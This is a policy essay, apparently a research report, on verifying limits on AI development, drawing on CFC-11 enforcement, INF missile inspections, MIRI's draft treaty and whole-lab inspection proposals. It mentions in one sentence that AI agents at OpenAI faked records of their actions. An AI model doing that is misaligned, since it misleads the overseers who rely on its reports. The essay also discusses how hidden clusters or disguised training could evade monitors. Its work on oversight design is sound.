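China's officials had powers that no treaty body had. Their *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which UNEP circulated, describes three hidden factories that they closed in 2018 and 2019. One was behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning province, and the other two were in idle industrial buildings in Henan. Officials dismantled or destroyed the sites, and police arrested several suspects.

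Officials also inspected 1,172 companies in the autumn of 2018 and 656 in the summer of 2019. After the first round, they fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan, or about $200,000. In the second, they sent samples from 37 companies for further tests. China's first criminal case over the gas followed, against Minghe Insulation Materials, which had used 850 tonnes in three years, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases*. One employee was sentenced to ten months in prison, and the company lost about $300,000 in fines and confiscated profits.

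The ministry also tightened control of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11, which 16 Chinese companies produced as a by-product. From June 2019 it sent teams to all 16 in two-week shifts and required the companies to install meters that record output. Watching 16 producers is much easier than watching the whole foam industry. For AI, the closest parallel would be the few factories that make advanced chips.

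China found very little CFC-11 compared with what the air measurements implied. The three factories held 43 tonnes and enough raw material to make roughly 220 more. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimated that unreported production worldwide averaged 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. At the lowest estimate, the CFC-11 and raw material in the factories amounted to about four days of production. Production was larger than the extra emissions because most of the gas stayed in the foam.

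This comparison is somewhat unfair, because a raid does not show how much a factory has already sold. But Minghe's use averaged only about 280 tonnes a year, or 1% of the lowest production estimate. From 2010 to mid-2018, officials counted 14 cases involving CFC-11 and seized 84 tonnes, according to China Daily. Either officials missed most of the producers, or the producers had stopped before officials arrived.

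### Emissions fall again

Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about the level of 2008 to 2012. At Mauna Loa, the correlation between CFC-11 and other industrial gases disappeared in 2019. Measurements at Gosan and Hateruma showed that eastern China's annual emissions were 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes lower than in 2014 to 2017. This accounted for 60 ± 30% of the global fall, so other regions probably contributed too. Emissions fell before the pandemic began, so it was not the cause.

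Montzka and colleagues think stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere probably explains the fall. The timing leaves some doubt about how much of it resulted from publicity. In eastern China, emissions of two chemicals linked to making CFC-11 fell one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 itself. Production there may therefore have started to decline in 2017, before the first study appeared in May 2018.

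### A failure of reporting and a success of enforcement

National self-reports left out at least five years of CFC-11 production. The Chinese government may have believed its own figures, since the factories were hidden and it has admitted that its monitoring was weak. Either way, other governments received the wrong figures.

National enforcement was much more effective once outsiders had published their evidence. Unlike scientists in Hawaii, Chinese police could raid a workshop in Liaoning. Other countries also had some influence over China through the Fund. Yang reports that Japan said it might be difficult to keep supporting the Fund at the same level if production continued in developing countries.

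But the Chinese government had little reason to protect the factories, because they were making a banned ingredient for cheap foam and legal substitutes existed. Frontier AI models matter far more to a government, and it might be secretly paying for the training itself. The CFC-11 case is good evidence that a government will act against small companies that embarrass it, but weak evidence that it would stop a project it wanted.

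The fall in CFC-11 emissions did not fix the reporting system. In 2023, 17.7% of members sent their yearly figures late, the worst record in ten years. While CFC-11 emissions fell, *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* describes growing emissions of another foam gas, although old products can release that gas too. China has been building its own air monitoring stations since 2021, according to *China's work progress on HFC-23 emission control*, a presentation by FECO, an office of the environment ministry. These stations could help Chinese officials find illegal factories sooner, but other governments would still want measurements that China did not control.

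### Does AI training leave a signal that no government can withhold?

NRDC's *With CFC-11 Success Comes a Time to Reflect (Pt.II)* calls air monitoring the treaty's "main backstop". Escaped CFC-11 spreads around the world, so scientists could measure it without China's permission, and any government that doubted them could take its own samples. The gas also lasts for decades, which let scientists work out in 2018 what had happened in 2013. AI training releases nothing comparable. A data centre gives off heat, but it also does so when its chips run permitted inference.

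Electricity use, satellite images and chip sales are the nearest substitutes for air measurements, but all are much weaker. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips uses roughly a hundred-thousandth of China's average electricity demand, whereas the extra CFC-11 raised world emissions by about a quarter. More detailed power readings might reveal training, but they come from meters inside the country, and its government can withhold them. Satellites come closest to air measurements because they need no permission, but they may miss smaller sites. Chip sales give a total to compare with what countries declare, but the chips that Epoch AI could not trace to an owner would fill about 450 clusters of 10,000. Neither satellites nor sales records show what the chips are computing.

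For AI training, even a signal as good as the one for CFC-11 might arrive too late. About five years passed between the first extra emissions and the study that revealed them, but a large training run can finish in a few weeks. A faster signal would require governments to agree to install measuring equipment in data centres, and a host government could then switch it off or refuse to let anyone read it.

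## Proposals for international inspection of AI laboratories and chips

AI training gives off no signal that every government can measure from outside, so inspectors would need access to the laboratories or the chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes placing human inspectors inside the leading American and Chinese companies. In November 2025 MIRI published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which relies mainly on tracking chips. Neither can work unless the United States and China both agree to it.

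### Whole-lab inspection

The AI Frontiers commentary, published on 5 August 2026, argues that people could check a slowdown in AI development now, through what it calls whole-lab inspection. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, suggested the idea. Many people who wanted a slowdown thought that checking one would require years of research into new monitoring technology. The commentary appeared a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international tools for slowing AI development.

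American inspectors would work in Chinese companies and Chinese inspectors in American ones. They could enter offices and data centres, question staff, and read the company's messages, work logs, code and computing records, but could not change any of them. AI Frontiers compares their access to that of a company's chief information security officer, but without the power to run anything.

Much of the evidence inspectors would need already exists. AI companies log their experiments and the jobs that staff submit to the chips. According to AI Frontiers, most also record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data. The companies would mainly have to give inspectors read access to these records.

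Inspectors might start with the list of jobs a laboratory ran on its chips. If it ran 4,000 jobs in a week and the largest 40 used 90% of the chip-hours, inspectors could read the code and messages behind those 40, ask the engineers what each job was for, and check a sample of the rest. To hide a large training run, the laboratory would have to falsify the job list, code, messages and electricity records consistently, and its engineers would have to give matching accounts.

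Inspectors with this access could also enforce narrower rules than a complete training halt. AI Frontiers suggests limiting how long AI agents may work without supervision, or forbidding them to start training runs. Inspectors could see which skills a reinforcement learning run was meant to improve, and allow training for medicine or safety while blocking training for general ability. A regulator with only power readings could not make these distinctions.

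Checking the largest jobs first would leave small experiments largely unchecked, although many new methods come from them. AI Frontiers also suggests that inspectors search the records with AI agents, either the company's own or trusted outside ones. The company's own agents would be a poor choice, since agents at OpenAI have faked records of their actions.

### Missile inspectors at the factory gate

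AI Frontiers points out that American and Russian inspectors spent more than two decades counting warheads at each other's bases. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, is a closer precedent because it put inspectors at factories.

For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Uppsala University). They watched every lorry that left to make sure none carried the banned SS-20 missile. The factory was still allowed to make the SS-25, a longer-range missile with a similar first stage, so the inspectors had to tell the two apart. Soviet inspectors did the same job at the Hercules plant in Utah, which had made rocket motors for a banned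 American missile.

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors stayed outside the missile factories. They could weigh any departing vehicle big enough to hold a banned missile, and x-ray some of them. This worked because a missile is many metres long and has to leave by road or rail. A trained AI model can be copied out over a network, so AI inspectors would have to go inside. The treaty shows that rivals can accept a permanent foreign presence at a factory gate, but neither side let the other read its engineers' messages.

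The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, and Russia began testing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, later that decade. American intelligence agencies discovered the violation, and Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 how Russia had disguised it. Russia flew the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test looked lawful alone, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

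Russia denied the accusation and said the missile's range was under 500 km. The United States had raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014, but its NATO allies did not jointly endorse the finding until December 2018. American officials had kept much of the evidence secret to protect their sources. The United States left the treaty in 2019. An intelligence agency that detected a secret training run might also need years to persuade other governments.

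Even if the Votkinsk inspectors had stayed, they might not have caught the 9M729 missile, because a different organisation designed it and Russia tested it elsewhere. Whole-lab inspectors might likewise miss a project outside the companies they had joined.

### Espionage and hidden laboratories

Inspectors who could read a company's code and messages would learn how it trains its models, and might pass this on to their own government or industry. AI Frontiers replies that a determined state could steal most of this information anyway. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs in internal chat rooms. Spies can bribe or threaten them, or break in through software and hardware.

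This reply is only partly convincing. An inspector would have permission to read everything, organised and up to date, while a thief gets fragments and risks exposure. The company with the better methods would also reveal more than it learned, and its government would notice. But a rival country could make less use of stolen methods while its own companies were under inspection and unable to train. The loss would matter more once the halt ended, especially if one side withdrew without warning.

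To detect hidden laboratories, AI Frontiers proposes comparing the chips that manufacturers have sold with those that laboratories declare, using satellite images and electricity data as a further check. The comparison would be imprecise at first. MIRI's draft estimates that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Inspectors would have to locate those chips before they could rely much on a match between sales and declarations.

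Satellites might not find every site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can confidently rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 chips, or even 100,000, although hiding the larger number would be difficult. Smaller sites are even harder to find. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and can use the same kind of air conditioning as 43% of American commercial buildings. Power records would help only if the electricity company cooperated, and aircraft would need permission to fly over the area.

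Inspectors may detect a hidden laboratory sooner through its staff than through its buildings. MIRI's draft estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 research staff, few enough that inspectors could notice if well-known researchers stopped coming to work. But a secret project might not need many of them. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

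AI Frontiers suggests that if either country refused inspection, the other could slow the refusing country's AI development through export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. The threat of these measures might lead a government to open its laboratories, or to hide them better. A country would not learn from sabotage how much training was still under way in the other.

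### Thresholds in the MIRI draft

MIRI's draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for extra duties. It would cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. Developers could still run existing models and train small ones freely up to 10^22 FLOP, but they would need permission for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

The limits are low by current standards. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, including the openly available Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24. MIRI chose cautious limits because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The draft would let the treaty's technical staff approve exceptions, such as medical systems or self-driving cars.

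A developer that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would submit all of its code and data, along with its FLOP estimate. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the training site would each have to approve the run in writing. They would also check that the code used only methods on an approved list. During training, the technical staff could ask for saved copies of the model and order a pause if its abilities worried them.

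The draft also requires countries to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips and to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. The limit comes from how long a small cluster would need to break the training ban. At about 10^15 operations a second per chip:

16 × 10^15 = 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second

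10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 6.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

The same chips would reach 10^22 operations, the level that requires permission, in about a week. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in a less precise number format, and MIRI assumes that a training run achieves half of that, which is a reasonable estimate.

Larger clusters are much faster, and the draft's registration plan allows for this:

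| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 | When MIRI expects registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer would therefore be registered at about the time they could first complete a banned run. Clusters of the two largest sizes could finish one sooner, but intelligence agencies probably know where most of them are. The treaty text is stricter than this plan, since it gives countries 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 chips. MIRI expects the smallest clusters to take much longer to find.

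The two-year calculation also assumes that each small cluster works alone. If 100 owners with 16 chips each worked together to train one model, their 1,600 chips could reach 10^24 in about a week. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, wherever they are, and bans research into training methods that would make this easier. Ansari reports that start-ups have already used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across continents, and that one project exchanged results between sites only once every 38 minutes. Whether these methods can produce frontier models is still uncertain.

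Better training methods would also weaken the limits. MIRI cites an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a run at the 10^24 limit would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, which is above the European threshold. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training, which is probably its most controversial provision and one of the hardest to check.

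### National police, joint inspectors and intelligence agencies

National authorities would do most of the searching inside their own borders. They could require owners to report their chips, obtain sales records, question data centre technicians and raid suspicious buildings. They could also buy chips from owners who didn't want to move them, or pose as buyers to catch smugglers. MIRI considers undercover purchases useful only domestically, because one country's police could not easily run them in another. National authorities would also punish companies and researchers who broke the rules.

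A joint body, which the draft calls the Coalition Technical Body, would check the results. It would receive each country's register of chips, with their locations and serial numbers, and an update every 90 days. Owners would have to give it 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until the body certified its destruction, to stop anyone from reporting working chips as scrap or repairing broken ones elsewhere.

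The joint body would also monitor what the chips were doing, using inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. If these methods couldn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. This rule is useful because it would give the operator a reason to cooperate.

New chips would be monitored from the factory, where a few companies dominate production. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Taiwan's disputed status would make it awkward for Taiwan to sign a treaty with China. MIRI suggests copying a nuclear arrangement under which Taiwan accepts international inspectors through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

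American and Chinese intelligence agencies would carry out their own checks. They could use satellites, intercepted communications and informers to look for sites that national police had missed or that a government was hiding. Each country would promise not to interfere with the other's monitoring. Informers and their families could receive asylum abroad. The joint body would have to give both governments everything it learned, unfiltered, so that each could reach its own conclusion.

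This division gives each kind of work to the people best able to do it. American police can search a warehouse in Ohio, but might leave a secret government project alone. Chinese intelligence might discover such a project, but couldn't arrest anyone or seize the chips. The joint inspectors would follow up what the intelligence agencies found, provided that the host government let them.

### The veto over inspections

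The draft makes that follow-up difficult. A country that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval. But approval requires consensus in an Executive Council that initially has only two members, the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

The MIRI draft also lets the host reject individual inspectors, and no country has to allow more than 20 challenge inspections a year. MIRI based the mechanism on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a host can't stop an inspection on its own. The United States can refuse chemical inspections on security grounds under its own law, whereas the MIRI draft would write a veto into the treaty.

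The veto would make it easier for both powers to sign, and its use would itself be a warning. The country whose request was vetoed could impose sanctions or withdraw from the treaty. But withdrawal requires 12 months' notice, and a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could pass 10^24 operations in just over a day. Without a rule that treats a veto as evidence of a violation, a government might wait for better proof while its rival continued training.

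The draft would allow countries to sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre if they had credible evidence of a serious violation and other measures had failed. Other members would agree not to retaliate against a proportionate strike. MIRI presents this as a deterrent. But the United States and China seem unlikely to accept a strike on their own territory as lawful, and a mistaken strike could start a war between nuclear powers.

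The threat of force could also discourage honest registration, just as the attacks on Iran's declared nuclear sites might discourage countries from declaring theirs. The draft would gather chips into known facilities, partly so that other countries could disable them if necessary. MIRI notes that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their nuclear forces under the START I treaty of 1991. Both had enough weapons to strike back after an attack, whereas a country could lose most of its AI computing capacity if an enemy destroyed a few dozen data centres.

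### Assurance that exposes secrets

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes need to visit. According to War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, each government chose its number by deciding how much uncertainty it could tolerate and how much spying it would risk, not by technical calculation. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

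The War on the Rocks article argues that the same trade-off would be worse for AI. To confirm that a training run had stayed below a limit, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site had, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were running. A rival could use this information to learn how fast the country could mobilise its computing capacity, where its bottlenecks were and which data centres served the military.

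Even a monitor that reported only the total FLOP used at a site each day might reveal a lot over time. After a year, an analyst could see when the laboratory started large projects, how often its equipment failed and how quickly it recovered. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and published research, the totals might show when the next model was due. The host would also have to consider what better AI systems could work out from the same records in ten years.

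The article proposes separating the evidence of compliance from all other information, and letting the host check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Chemical weapons inspectors use software that does something similar, reporting only substances on its list. Nobody yet knows whether this could work on AI chips against a government determined to cheat. Filtering also creates new doubts about what the monitor has discarded, which could lead domestic opponents of the treaty to demand more access and reopen the argument.

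Whole-lab inspection avoids the filtering problem by giving up most of the secrecy. MIRI's draft falls in between, letting inspectors examine code and data on site but not take storage devices away. Sensitive facilities could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. But the duty to pass everything to both governments would weaken these protections. An American company might trust a joint inspector with its chip records and still object to Chinese intelligence receiving them.

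The War on the Rocks article considers a more modest agreement, in which each side would only have to declare training runs above a certain size in advance. This could be easier to accept than a training halt because declared development could continue. A government that believed a short lead could bring lasting dominance might still refuse, since advance notice would help its rival respond.

### How sixty years of treaties chose their inspectors

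During a two-day research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for patterns in a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases and used inspectors from an international organisation in 4.9%. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation in 47.4% of cases.

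These percentages are consistent with 61 mechanisms from two-country treaties, 3 of which used international inspectors, and 38 from larger treaties, 18 of which did. The researchers explain that two governments can arrange to visit each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections in a larger treaty would be hard to coordinate. An international organisation's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

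International inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by rival governments. This comparison is based on only about 21 mechanisms with international inspectors, some of which belong to the same treaties. Examples of remote monitoring include the IAEA's cameras and seals and the network of 337 facilities that monitors for nuclear tests. For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of computing, with visits when something looks wrong.

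In the database, all ten promises not to interfere with satellites and other national monitoring appeared in two-country treaties, as did all seven bans on concealment. A treaty with many members that protected satellite monitoring, such as MIRI's draft, would therefore be new.

The database records what governments agreed to, but not whether the inspections caught cheating. Governments also tend to choose rules that suit treaties they already expect to keep. The figures are so good evidence that mutual inspection between two rivals is normal, but weaker evidence that it would work for AI.

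Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new AI organisation modelled on the OPCW but relying more on automatic monitoring. An unusual reading, such as an unexplained rise in a data centre's power use, would trigger a visit without any country having to make an accusation. This would avoid the veto in MIRI's draft, as long as the host couldn't dispute the alarm indefinitely. Someone would still have to decide how sensitive to make the alarm, since a low threshold would waste inspectors' time on faults such as broken cooling systems and a high one could let a careful violator go undetected.

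### Paying and trusting the inspectors

Recruiting AI inspectors would be harder than recruiting nuclear or chemical inspectors. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, so it loses experienced people.

If an inspectorate assigned one person to every 25 of the roughly 5,000 researchers at the leading companies, it would need 200 inspectors. They would cost $26 million a year at the top of the current international pay range, or $100 million at $500,000 each. Even $100 million is less than the cost of renting 10,000 AI chips for a year. Governments that could bear the cost of halting a multibillion-dollar industry could probably pay inspectors well.

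High salaries would not remove conflicts of interest. An inspector might overlook a company's violation in the hope of a job there, or might come from a competitor and want to harm the company. A treaty could require a waiting period before inspectors joined the industry, but engineers whose skills go out of date quickly would want compensation. Foreign inspectors might secretly work for their own intelligence services. Countries that agreed to mutual inspection would expect this risk, and would probably escort inspectors and record what they read.

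The rules would need regular revision too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the 1997 chemical weapons procedures still largely work, but that AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months. An inspector trained to recognise today's reinforcement learning might not recognise the methods that replace it.

### Tools for a regulator and tools for a treaty

Ansari compared 20 technical tools for governing AI chips and judged how well each would suit a national regulator, an agreement between two countries, a treaty with many members, or companies acting voluntarily. Some of the closest matches were:

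| Setting | Tools that suit it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| National regulator | Cloud companies' billing records, identity checks on customers, software that recognises training | Available now or fairly soon |
| Agreement between two countries | Tracking chips' locations, remote checks of chips, export and supply controls | Partly in use |
| Treaty with many members | Chips that meter their own work, cryptographic proof of training, hardware off-switches, physical inspection | Six to eight years or more for the chip-based tools |

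A national regulator can use simple tools because it can demand records from a cloud company and punish it for lying. Ansari reports that software in cooperative data centres has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. A treaty body would have to consider that the host government might have helped the company disguise these signs, and researchers haven't systematically tested the software against such deception.

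The tools proposed for a treaty are meant to make the evidence harder to fake. Under one design, a small extra processor in a sealed case would monitor every instruction that reached the AI chip and count the operations. Under another, a developer would prove mathematically how it had trained a model, without revealing the data. A treaty would need these tools most, but they are also the least mature. Ansari found no working version of either that was ready for the largest training runs.

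Chips may not need perfect security against tampering. Ansari argues that even a powerful state couldn't economically open and alter thousands of chips one by one, so a treaty could rely on seals that show tampering, as nuclear inspections do. The greater danger is that a government could put a secret weakness into every chip at the factory. The country that hosts the factory would be best placed to do this, so other treaty members would want to examine the design and sample the finished chips.

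Countries that import chips would hardly accept hardware off-switches controlled by the United States. One proposal that Ansari discusses would require several governments to approve a training run before the chips would perform it. This would prevent one government from acting alone, but it would also let a group of governments shut down another country's industry for unrelated reasons.

Treaty members could require new features in AI chips only while a few companies make them, and Ansari estimates that this concentration might erode between about 2032 and 2036. Even if work began now, tools that take six to eight years to develop and spread would arrive at around the same time. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, so governments or chipmakers may have made more progress in secret.

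The strongest argument for whole-lab inspection is that human inspectors could start while engineers built better monitoring equipment. Ansari's survey covers tools for checking chips, but a person can already read a code change or ask an engineer what a computing job was for. However, each government would have to let a rival see much more than a mature monitoring tool would need to reveal.

### American and Chinese positions in late 2026

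By the end of 2026, the United States and China were talking about AI safety but had announced no inspections. Axios reported that the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Presidents Trump and Xi met in September. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Such a channel could let one side ask about a suspicious event before reacting, but would give neither side access to evidence.

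Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen in November. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, although he said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called for the two countries to work together to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. China's foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but its account described no specific safety mechanism.

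Trump's objection to global rules would seriously hinder the organisation that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose. He might more readily accept an agreement between only two countries, and such treaties usually provide for mutual inspection. Xi has also asked for wider cooperation, calling for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July. Neither leader has publicly indicated that he would let the other's inspectors into his country's companies.

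MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt its draft in one step. It describes a possible sequence that begins with joint declarations and early work on monitoring, then moves to secure communication channels like the one announced in September. At that stage, the two countries would also confidentially tell each other every year where their large data centres were, and give notice of major training runs. Inspectors could later compare those notices with what they found, but each government would already have decided how much to reveal about its own industry.
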